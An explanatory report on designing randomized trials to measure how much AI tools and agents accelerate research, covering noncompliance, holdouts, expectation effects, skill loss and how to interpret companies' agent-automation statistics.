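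If researchers withhold a task before the coin flip, the result covers a narrower range of work, but the comparison stays fair. Abandoning a task after the flip can bias the comparison, which was already a concern in the first trial. This time, some participants were less likely to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the trial underestimated how much AI helped.

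METR considered several other problems less severe. Some programmers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Others found it hard to record their hours when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these programmers. This assumes that people can tell which tasks AI helps with most. They may not be able to, since the programmers in the first trial expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to examine how the effect varied. Across the whole sample, AI reduced completion time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which programmers had predicted, before the coin flip, that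 AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest.

That difference only weakly supports METR's argument. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because higher cutoffs seemed to give larger differences. It also didn't estimate the uncertainty in the difference. The cutoff also tends to separate long tasks from short ones, since nobody can save an hour on a half-hour task.

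TFD also estimated a separate effect for each programmer, and the largest was a 25% reduction. To gauge how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the programmers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. This gave an overall reduction of 20%. TFD stresses that this estimate is not a real correction, because nobody has data on the missing work.

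The assumption could be wrong in either direction. METR reported how many programmers held back some tasks but not how many tasks they held back, and half may be far too many. But the missing tasks could also be unlike any in the sample. If programmers had held back one task in ten, and AI would have cut each of those from 20 hours to two, including them would raise the average saving from 6% to 25% on the regression's log scale.

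METR has suggested several ways to reduce the problem. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could make people more willing to follow their assignment. Giving everyone a fixed task would prevent them from withholding tasks. Randomizing by programmer instead of by task would also make withholding less of a problem, but it would reduce the trial's statistical power, and more people would probably refuse to take part because some would have to do all their tasks without AI.

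### When controls use the tool anyway

An employer can assign its whole staff by lottery instead of recruiting volunteers, so nobody can opt out of the data. But some people assigned to work without the tool may still use it, and some who are assigned to use it may not.

Suppose a company gives a random half of its engineers an AI agent and asks the others to work without it. In the treatment group, 90% of engineers use the agent, but in the control group 40% use it too. Engineers in the treatment group finish 11 tasks a month on average, and those in the control group finish 10.

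The intention-to-treat effect is therefore one task a month. This is the company's gain from handing out the agent under these rules, but it understates the benefit of using the agent because many in the control group used it too.

The instrumental-variable method corrects for this by treating the lottery as a source of random variation in use. Being assigned the agent raised the share of users by 50 percentage points and average output by one task. If the lottery affected output only by changing who used the agent, the whole gain came from the half of the engineers whose use it changed. Their average gain is therefore

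(11 − 10) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 2

The next table shows invented figures that would produce these results. The company can infer the shares in the second column. The 40% of controls who use the agent would presumably use it in either group, and the 10% of treated engineers who don't use it would presumably not use it as controls either.

| Engineers who would use the agent | Share | Tasks if assigned the agent | Tasks if assigned to control |
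|---|---|---|---|
| Only if assigned it | 50% | 10 | 8 |
| In either group | 40% | 13 | 13 |
| In neither group | 10% | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | 11 | 10 |

Comparing everyone who used the agent with everyone who didn't would overstate the agent's effect. In this example, users finish 11.8 tasks on average and non-users finish 8, but almost half of that 3.8-task gap exists because the people who insist on using the agent finish more tasks than colleagues who use it only when assigned it. Excluding everyone who broke the rules would still overstate the effect, with a gap of 3.3 tasks, because it removes the people who insist on using the agent from the control group but not from the treated group.

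Besides random assignment, the instrumental-variable estimate assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using the agent only if the company assigns them to the control group. It also assumes that the assignment affects output only through researchers' use of the agent. That assumption fails if researchers in the control group slow down out of resentment, or if they benefit from code that colleagues in the treatment group wrote with the agent.

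Counting people as either users or non-users can also distort the estimate. An engineer who would use the agent all day if it were assigned to her might open it only twice a week as a control, because she would have to hide it. She counts as a user in both cases. If every engineer who would use the agent in either group behaved this way, and finished 12.5 tasks as a control instead of 13, the controls' average would fall to 9.8. The estimate would rise to 2.4 tasks, although the agent still adds only two for engineers who use it only because the lottery assigned it to them.

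The result also leaves out the 40% who would use the agent whichever group they were assigned to. The company never observes them without it, so the trial can't measure their gain. They may well gain the most, since they are willing to break the rules to keep it. If they would finish only nine tasks without the agent, their gain is four, and the average gain among everyone who would use it when assigned is 2.9 instead of 2. At an AI developer, those who would use the agent regardless of assignment could include most of the research staff.

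Noncompliance also makes a trial less informative. The correction here doubles both the estimate and the width of its confidence interval. To detect the same effect of two tasks, the company would need about four times as many engineers as with full compliance, or about 100 times as many if 80% of the controls used the agent. The correction would also magnify small errors. With a gap in use of only ten percentage points, resentment that reduced the controls' average output by a tenth of a task would add a whole task to the estimate.

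### The price of going without

Stricter enforcement would give a clearer answer, but it would reduce the company's output. If a tool makes people U times as productive, someone who loses it loses a fraction 1 − 1/U of her output. The next table uses this fraction to estimate how much a company would lose, in days of its total output, by withholding a tool for one quarter (65 working days).

| Uplift from the tool | 5% of staff without it | 50% of staff without it |
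|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 days | 5 days |
| 2 | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 2.4 days | 24 days |

The calculation assumes that everyone's output is equally valuable and does not account for compute. If compute limits research, the company would lose less, because other teams could use the compute the control teams left unused. It could lose much more if a control team delayed a large training run.

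A trial slows research very little if the AI tool isn't much help, and only a fairly small amount if the tool is very useful but the control group is small. A company of 1,000 researchers could keep 50 of them without AI for a quarter and lose two or three days of progress, even with an uplift of 4. But 50 people may be only five teams, too few to measure anything except a very large effect.

The company would also save the money the control group would have spent on AI. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices in October 2026. That comes to about $156,000 per researcher over 65 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

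Researchers assigned to work without AI may also want compensation. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, which is $7,250 for someone who earns $25,000 a month. Going by these answers, if a company offered everyone 29% to work without AI, about half would still refuse. Those who accepted would be the people who value AI least, so the comparison would have the same selection problem as METR's trial.

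METR regards these answers as weak evidence. It didn't know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some people gave amounts above their estimated salary. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their work, so what they would pay for a tool may differ greatly from the tool's value to their employer.

METR suggests repeating the question, this time with some chance that respondents actually lose their AI for a month. People would then have a reason to answer carefully. If the choice of who lost access were purely random, those people would also form a small control group.

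### 30% of compute or 40% of headcount

In a survey that OpenAI published in November 2026, researchers said how much of their team's resources, rather than salary, they would give up to avoid losing the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median researcher would part with 30% of the team's compute or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The survey covered 101 research staff, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

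Turning these answers into an uplift requires further assumptions. Someone who would give up at most 40% of the headcount must think that 60 people with agents achieve as much as 100 without them. If agents only make people's own work more productive, that is an uplift of 100/60, or 1.67. For the answer about compute, the implied uplift depends on how labour and compute combine. If they have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, giving up 30% of compute implies an uplift of 1.43. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, the same answer implies an uplift of 2.04.

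Each figure describes what researchers think they would lose. Nobody at OpenAI had to give up compute or colleagues, and nobody observed a team working without agents. The answers also depend on whether people imagined using older agents instead or none at all. A team that has planned its next three months around agents may lose more by giving them up than it gained by adopting them, because its plans would no longer work.

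Small changes in a question can also produce very different answers. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

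OpenAI's question does reflect the value of AI to the company more closely than METR's, because it concerns giving up the company's compute and staff rather than an employee's pay. The answers could also help the company plan a trial, because they indicate which teams would object most to losing their agents.

### Controls that keep some AI

A company can avoid most of these objections by leaving everyone with some access to AI. The following designs all do this, except that a holdout leaves some people without AI for a few days. But each design measures something different.

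| Design | What the controls have | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access | Existing tools until a set date | Gain from the new tool during the wait |
| Short random holdout | No AI for a few days or weeks | Loss when people who are used to AI suddenly go without |
| Randomized token budget | A smaller allowance of AI | Gain from extra use, within the range of the budgets |
| Randomized training or encouragement | The same AI without extra help | Gain from the help, or from the use it adds |
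| Previous model | An older model | Gain from the newer model over the older one |

Delayed access works like a staggered rollout, so it can measure the tool's effect only while some people are still waiting. They may not wait for long. Microsoft's trial of Copilot ended early because people in the control group asked for the tool.

A short holdout compares AI with no AI, but people may postpone work until they get AI back, as some may have done during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Suppose an engineer normally finishes ten tasks a week with AI and would finish eight without it. In her holdout week she postpones one of those eight, so she finishes seven that week and 11 the next. Comparing the holdout week with a normal one gives a loss of three tasks, but the loss over both weeks is two. The company should therefore keep counting tasks for some time after it restores access.

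People may also do worse without AI because they have just been using it. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot and some without. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used it skipped or failed more of these than those who had not. A second experiment with 667 people gave similar results. Solving simple fraction problems is very different from doing AI research, and each experiment lasted only about 15 minutes. But if the same happens to researchers, a holdout would overstate how much AI helps them compared with never having had it.

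Randomized token budgets let every researcher keep using AI but vary how much each can use. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill language model use. A company might randomly give its researchers budgets of $1,200, $2,400 or $4,800 a day and compare their output. This would show whether the extra spending is worthwhile, which a company may want to know anyway. The answer could matter a great deal at OpenAI, where usage at the 90th percentile came to $23,000 a day in October.

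A budget affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. A researcher who uses $500 worth of tokens a day does the same work under all three budgets, so the trial mostly measures the effect on heavy users. It barely measures the effect of the first dollars spent, which probably buy the most valuable help. Suppose output rises by 5% each time the budget doubles, however small the budget. Then a budget of $2,400 a day would give an uplift of 1.7 over $1 a day, or 2.4 over one cent a day. Halving a budget never brings it to zero, so this pattern can't give an uplift over no AI.

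The company can randomize training or encouragement without restricting anyone's use of AI. It offers a random half of its staff coaching, help with setting up agents, or reminders to use them. Comparing the two halves measures the effect of the offer, and the instrumental-variable method can then estimate the effect of the additional AI use it prompted.

The offer has to change what people do, though, and AI developers' staff already use these tools heavily. By mid-October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Such a company would do better to encourage heavier use. If coaching raised the share of researchers running at least 16 agents from 10% to 25%, and raised average output by 1.5%, the estimated gain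 for those who moved up to that level would be 10%. The estimate would be too high if the coaching also taught people to design better experiments, since that would raise their output however many agents they ran.

A previous-model control lets everyone use a capable AI model for the whole trial. METR used this control in its November pilot, and an AI developer could repeat the comparison with every release. The comparison measures only relative uplift, not AI's total effect, because nobody in the trial works without AI.

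This design can also miss large gains that build up gradually. If each of 12 successive models makes researchers 1.1 times as productive as the one before, the 12 together make them 3.1 times as productive. But an effect of 1.1 is far too small for a trial with 20 teams per group to detect reliably. Multiplying the results of 12 trials would give the right total on average, but the errors would accumulate. Even with many more teams, enough to narrow each trial's 95% interval to about 20% in either direction, the interval for the total would run from about 1.6 to 6.2.

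## How do novelty, learning and expectations distort the results?

In a drug trial, researchers can give the control group a placebo, so patients don't know which treatment they are getting. A company can't do this with an AI assistant, because people have to read its answers and decide what to ask next. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point, and noted that part of a measured effect may therefore come from what people expect of AI.

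The next table lists four effects that can distort the comparison. For each, it shows whether the measured speedup would be too high or too low compared with the speedup once people are used to the tool.

| Effect | Group | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early enthusiasm for something new | Treated | Too high in a short trial |
| Time spent learning the tool | Treated | Too low in a short trial |
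| Extra effort, because people know someone is measuring them or expect AI to help | Either | Too high if the treated group responds more, too low if the controls do |
| Discouragement or rivalry | Control | Too high if controls give up, too low if they try to prove they can keep up |

Being in a trial can also make people use a tool badly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, several programmers in METR's trial said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. Those who were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it as they normally would, but METR didn't consider the difference clear.

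### Four weeks or six months

Suppose a company gives an AI agent to a random half of its teams. The agent adds two experiments a month once a team can use it well, but learning to use it takes time away from experiments for the first three months. Enthusiasm adds one experiment in the first month.

| Experiments per team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
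| Control teams | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from skilled use | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Lost to learning | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from enthusiasm | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treated teams | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Trials of different lengths would give different but correct figures for the agent's effect on output. A four-week trial would find a 10% reduction. A six-month trial would find an average increase of 10%, and an increase of 20% over its last three months.

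Short trials can also overstate the gain. In the open-source projects that He and colleagues studied, the extra output after setting up Cursor came almost entirely in the first two months, so a four-week trial would have suggested a gain that didn't last. Enthusiasm may have worn off, but the code also seems to have become more complex, which could have slowed later work.

A company can look for these patterns by plotting the effect against weeks of use, but each point is based on less data than the overall average. If results were independent from month to month, the error in one month's estimate would be about 2.4 times the error in the six-month average.

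METR's trial shows how much a plot of speedup against experience can depend on one programmer. METR grouped tasks by how many hours the programmer had already used Cursor, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours, AI seemed to give a speedup of about 25%, but all of those tasks came from one programmer. After METR published the results, a second programmer admitted they had misreported their experience, which was actually more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this programmer down, and including their tasks brings the estimate for the group beyond 50 hours to roughly zero.

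Another remedy is to let people practise before the measurements start. Some of Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested introductory training, or selecting people who already use AI well. The one expert from an AI company thought a complete novice would gain little from AI at first but might do much better after six months. Few people at an AI developer are novices, though they may still need new habits to use a new agent.

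It is hard to know in advance how much practice is enough. METR's result barely changed when the analysis excluded each programmer's first few tasks with AI, up to a maximum of eight. Eight tasks at about two hours each give about 16 hours of practice, which may be too little to master a tool. Excluding a practice period also hides the output lost while people learn. If the company in the example started measuring in month four, it would find a gain of 20% but miss that the treated teams' total output only caught up with the controls' at the end of month three. And if the practice takes months, the company may replace the agent before the trial ends.

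### Better light at Hawthorne

The idea that people work harder when someone studies them is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils. According to the popular account, output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer, because the workers responded to the attention.

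Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, analysed the original data from the lighting experiments, which experts had believed lost. Every lighting change took effect on a Monday, because staff adjusted the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

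The longer trends aren't convincing either. In the second year, the engineers continued the experiments in only one of the three rooms. Output there peaked at about 20% above its original level, but output also rose substantially in a room where the experiments had stopped. When the experiments paused for the summer, output fell in all three rooms, so the season probably explains the drop.

Levitt and List did find some weak evidence of an effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments, after adjusting for the weather, the amount of light and general trends. This difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Workers also seemed to respond more to changes in artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to changes in daylight. But a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

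The data can't rule out that being watched affects output. They cover only three rooms, and the factory was already recording output before the first lighting change, so they can't show the effect of recording. But they remove the most famous reason to expect a large effect. In a randomized rollout, the company also logs both groups' work the same way, so being watched distorts the comparison only if one group reacts more than the other.

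### Help from an AI that doesn't exist

Researchers can study expectations separately by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments using word puzzles, with 369 and 100 participants. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and after finishing they still believed it had helped. Those with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

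In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants distinguished letters on a screen. The researchers told some that an AI would improve their performance and others that it would worsen it, but there was no AI. Both groups expected to do well with the AI, and both did somewhat better when they thought it was on. A company therefore probably can't remove its staff's high expectations with a sceptical briefing.

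*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that using a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support raised participants' expectations but did not measurably improve their performance. The study describes earlier findings on performance as inconsistent.

These tasks are much simpler than research, but the results suggest that expectations affect people's beliefs about their performance more reliably than the performance itself. That is a bigger problem for staff polls than for trials that use activity logs.

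*AI Washing* recommends either using a placebo or other suitable control group, or recording people's expectations. A company could ask everyone before the lottery how much they expect to gain, then check whether the people with the highest expectations gained the most. If they did, that wouldn't prove that their expectations caused the gain, since they may know that the tool suits their work.

The company should try to remove the effect of expectations only if it wants to know how much the model itself contributes, or if staff's confidence in AI won't last. If that confidence makes them more productive for years, the increase is part of what the company gains from the tool.

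### Slower without it

People who have used AI for a long time may also have become worse at working without it. METR's 2025 trial raised the possibility that an apparent speedup among experienced users could come mostly from weaker performance on the tasks without AI.

Suppose an engineer finished 10 tasks a month before she had an AI agent. After a year with one she finishes 13, but if she loses it she finishes only 8. A holdout would give an uplift of 13/8, or 1.63, while a comparison with her old output gives 1.3. If she would have improved to 11 tasks by now without ever using AI, the uplift over that baseline is 13/11, or 1.18.

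The holdout correctly measures what the company would lose by switching the agent off today, but part of that loss comes from the engineer's dependence on the agent. Research acceleration depends on the figure of 1.18, which a holdout can't provide.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI stops programmers from learning something new. The study, which came out of a research programme run by Anthropic, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

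The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. A gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group was slightly faster at the tasks, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was in questions about debugging. The typical control participant had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the controls more. Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the difference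 may reflect the people in each group rather than how they used the assistant.

The study lasted about an hour and tested whether participants learned a new skill, not whether they lost an old one. They also had less reason to learn Trio than if they had needed it for their jobs. But AI research constantly requires new tools and methods. An engineer who lets an agent handle each new library for a year could be slower without the agent, even if she has forgotten nothing.

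*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the fraction-problem experiments that Live Science described, which measured unaided performance directly. In the first experiment, people who had just lost their chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, while the controls solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before giving anyone AI, and the gap was smaller, with 71% for the chatbot group and 77% for the controls.

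Even this smaller gap may reflect a sudden loss of motivation more than a loss of skill. A company could help separate the two by plotting the output of people in a holdout week by week. If the engineer's output climbed from 8 tasks a month back towards 10, at least part of the original drop would be temporary. A holdout of a few days is too short to show this.

### Swapping the groups

In a crossover trial, half the participants start with the tool and half without it, and the groups swap halfway through. This lets the company compare each person's work with and without the tool, but the first period can affect the second. In the following example, AI adds two tasks a month, but people who have just used it finish 9 tasks without it instead of 10.

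| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 12 | 9 |
| AI second | 10 | 12 |

The first group appears to gain three tasks from AI and the second group two, so the trial's estimate is 2.5 instead of 2. Carry-over can also make AI look less useful. If people learned something from AI that raised their later unaided output to 11 tasks, the estimate would be 1.5.

A break between the periods helps if the carry-over fades by itself, but people may not regain a skill without practising it. Using only the first month gives the correct answer here, but the company can then no longer compare people with themselves. The company could also test for carry-over by comparing the groups' totals, which are 21 and 22 tasks and would be equal without carry-over. But people's totals differ for many other reasons, so a small trial would probably miss a gap of one task.

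### Hiding the model's name

A company can't hide whether someone has an AI assistant, but it can sometimes hide which model the assistant uses. Hiding the model would suit a trial that compares a new model with the previous one, as METR's November pilot did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Both groups would use the same interface, with no model name on the screen. If nobody could tell who had the newer model, enthusiasm and resentment should affect both groups about equally.

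The company could also measure the effect of the name by showing it to a random half of each group. Suppose people with the new model produce 1.3 times as much as those with the old one when they know which model they have, and 1.2 times as much when they don't. Knowing the name then multiplies the measured ratio by 1.3/1.2, or about 1.08. Detecting such a small difference would take far more people than most developers could spare.

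Hiding the model's name may not work for long at an AI developer, where staff know the models well. One model may respond faster or have a recognisable style, and users can ask it what it is. The company can check by asking participants to guess which model they have. If they can't tell, about half will guess correctly. It should ask early in the trial, because later participants may guess correctly just because the newer model has worked better for them.

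This information is easier to hide from graders and analysts, and Paskov and colleagues' experts suggested doing so. Analysts, for example, can work with groups labelled X and Y until they have settled on a method. Hiding the groups keeps graders' and analysts' opinions of AI from influencing the result, but it doesn't correct for changes in the participants' effort. If the treated teams are so keen on their new agent that they work at weekends, their reports may really be better, and analysts using blind grades would attribute the whole improvement to the agent.

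## What is the treatment when AI agents run the research?

The designs so far treat an AI tool as something a team either has or doesn't have. That fit GitHub Copilot in 2022, but it doesn't fit AI agents, because researchers with identical access can use them in very different ways. One researcher might ask questions in a chat window and write the code herself. Another might supervise twenty agents, each running a different experiment. A third might give an agent a whole project on Monday and read the result on Friday. If a trial puts all three in the treatment group, the average effect depends on how many people work in each way.

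People's habits also change quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run at least three agents at once at some point each week. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's AI tools produced over 50 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. In a trial that covered those months, "access to AI" would have meant something different at the end than at the start, even for the same person.

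### Specifying the treatment

A company therefore has to specify at least five things before the trial starts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much detail this takes. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave them six days for each.

| To specify | Choice by Kirgis and colleagues | How it could change a trial's result |
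|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.8, set to reason at great length | A newer version may finish tasks that this one fails |
| Tools | The agent software OpenClaw, the web, email and AI services that review papers | An agent that can't launch experiments can only write code |
| Permissions | Full use of a virtual computer | An agent that needs approval for each step has to wait for a person |
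| Budget | $3,000 for the model, plus credits for the chips that run experiments | A small budget rules out large experiments |
| Human involvement | A software fix, a one-day extension and a request for clearer writing | Each correction makes the result partly a person's work |

Human involvement is probably the hardest of these to hold constant. OpenAI reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Many of those tasks would count as failures if a trial banned interventions, but with no limit, the trial would also measure how well people supervise. The company could set a limit, such as two corrections per task, or record how long people spend making corrections.

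### Timing four agents at once

METR's 2025 trial measured how many hours a programmer spent on each task, which works if people do one thing at a time. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work.

An engineer might have four tasks that would each take her four hours by hand. For each one, she spends 20 minutes briefing an agent, the agent runs for three hours, and she spends 40 minutes checking and correcting the result. She briefs all four agents in turn, waits for the first to finish, and then checks the results in the same order. There are at least four ways to time this work.

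| What the company times | By hand | With agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own working time | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 |
| Time until all four tasks are finished | 16 hours | 6 hours | 2.7 |
| Average time from starting a task to finishing it | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | 0.9 |
| Her working time plus the agents' running time | 16 hours | 16 hours | 1 |

The first row shows how much labour the agents save, though the company gets the full benefit only if she has other work to do during the two hours of waiting. The third row matters when the next decision depends on one particular result, because that result arrives slightly later than it would have if she had worked by hand. The last row means little, because an hour of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. An agent can repeat the same failed step all night, or stop early. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues,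 the agents finished with hours left and over half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still rejected the papers.

A company can avoid choosing between these speedups by giving each group the same amount of time and comparing what they produce, as METR did with eight hours of active work in its November pilot. When agents run in parallel, the company also has to limit the calendar time. Otherwise someone could spread eight hours of supervision over a month of agent work.

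### Randomizing research questions

When AI agents run the research, a company can randomize research questions instead of researchers. It lists the questions it wants to answer and randomly chooses how to pursue each one. A researcher is no longer a natural unit of randomization when she has agents working on twenty questions, and if an agent carries out a whole project, there may be hardly anyone to assign.

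If ten researchers each propose six questions, the company has 60 units instead of ten. It could assign two of each researcher's questions to people alone, two to people with AI, and two to AI alone, so that differences between researchers' fields and standards largely cancel out. With only 20 questions per group, and answers that vary in value as much as the teams' output in the earlier examples, the trial could reliably detect a difference between any two groups only if it were at least 2.4-fold.

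The questions also have to be fairly independent. If an agent writes a data-processing program for one question, a researcher may reuse it for another that she is supposed to answer without AI. Time saved on one question can also go to another. Suppose she has five days for a question with AI and five for a control question without it. If the agents save her two days on the first and she spends them on the second, the control question gets seven days of her work instead of five. Fixing her hours on each question would prevent this.

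A list of questions already contains much of the researchers' judgment. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

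A trial that starts with questions already chosen can't measure how much AI helps people choose them. To measure that help too, the company could randomize broader goals, such as halving the cost of one stage of training, and let each group choose its own questions. But the company would have fewer goals than questions to randomize, and each goal would take longer.

### People, agents or both

Chan and colleagues propose comparing people with AI, people alone, and AI alone. The gap between people with AI and people alone is the uplift. The gap between AI alone and people alone shows how close agents are to replacing researchers on those tasks. This is separate from uplift, because agents could do worse than people at every task and still make people much faster.

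The company has to decide in advance how people and agents will work together. Chan and colleagues suggest rules on whether people may review the AI's output, redirect it, provide context or take over parts of the task. If people mainly oversee the agents and the combined group does best, their oversight improves the results. The same result wouldn't show this if people and agents mostly worked side by side without interacting. Chan and colleagues also recommend stating how skilled the participants are, since this affects the gaps between the groups. Agents will look better compared with new graduates than with the company's best researchers.

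A fair comparison also needs budgets that are equal in either time or money. The next table assumes that a researcher costs $2,000 a day and that agents cost $2,400 a day, which was OpenAI's median in October.

| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 5 days, $10,000 | 5 days, $22,000 | 5 days, $12,000 |
| Equal money | 5 days, $10,000 | 2.3 days, $10,000 | 4.2 days, $10,000 |

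If the groups get equal time, the combined group of people and agents might do best because it costs more than twice as much as people alone. If the groups get equal money, the trial would help a company decide whether to hire researchers or buy more AI. The equal-time version comes closer to measuring research acceleration, because the company adds agents to its existing staff. In both versions, each group needs the same amount of compute for experiments. If the agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, the company should deduct the compute they use from their group's share.

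All three groups should also work in the same period with the same model, which didn't happen in a robotics experiment that Import AI (2026) describes. People with access to a Claude model were about twice as effective as people without it, and took 181 minutes to complete all the tasks. In a later run, a newer model, Opus 4.7, completed all but one of the tasks on its own in under ten minutes. The difference in time combines the effect of removing the people with the effect of a better model, so it doesn't show how much the people slowed the work down.

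OpenAI polled researchers internally about a similar choice but did not run a comparison. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that they find the new model very useful, but it doesn't measure how much more they would produce with it.

### Agents on unpublished questions

The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes close to testing AI alone on whole research questions. It used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about how far one can control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The researchers behind the papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches,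 and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults on rented machines. The papers failed because of the agents' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised the experimental design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had similar problems.

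Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators underestimated how well the agents could do engineering, the part of research where agents could already be saving people time.

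The study isn't a randomized estimate of acceleration, because nobody assigned its two questions at random to people or agents. The original authors had worked on the questions for months, so no human group had the same six days and budget. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Most importantly, no group of people used the agents. A researcher who chose the experiments herself and had an agent do all the engineering might finish much sooner, even though the agent's own paper would fail.

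Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) compared automated alignment researchers (AI agents that work on making AI systems safe) with 28 human researchers. That is a larger human group, but comparing agents with people still doesn't estimate how much AI speeds up research.

### Why 26% of the work isn't a 26% gain

Companies also report how much work agents do, which measures how intensively they use AI. According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

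The same 26% could have very different effects on research speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work that staff used to do and needed no supervision, staff could finish the rest in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. If they spent as long directing and checking Claude as they would have spent doing that work themselves, the uplift would be 1. If the 26% consisted of extra analyses that nobody needed, output would rise but research might not speed up. The uplift could also be greater than 1.35 if Claude helped with the other 74% without leading it.

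A success rate has the same limitation, because it doesn't include the time spent on failures. For example, 100 tasks that each take a person three hours would take 300 hours by hand. If staff give them all to agents, spend half an hour briefing and checking per task, and redo the 54 failures by hand, the work takes 50 + 162 = 212 hours, a speedup of about 1.4. If briefing and checking took an hour and a half per task, the total would be 312 hours, and staff would have been faster without the agents.

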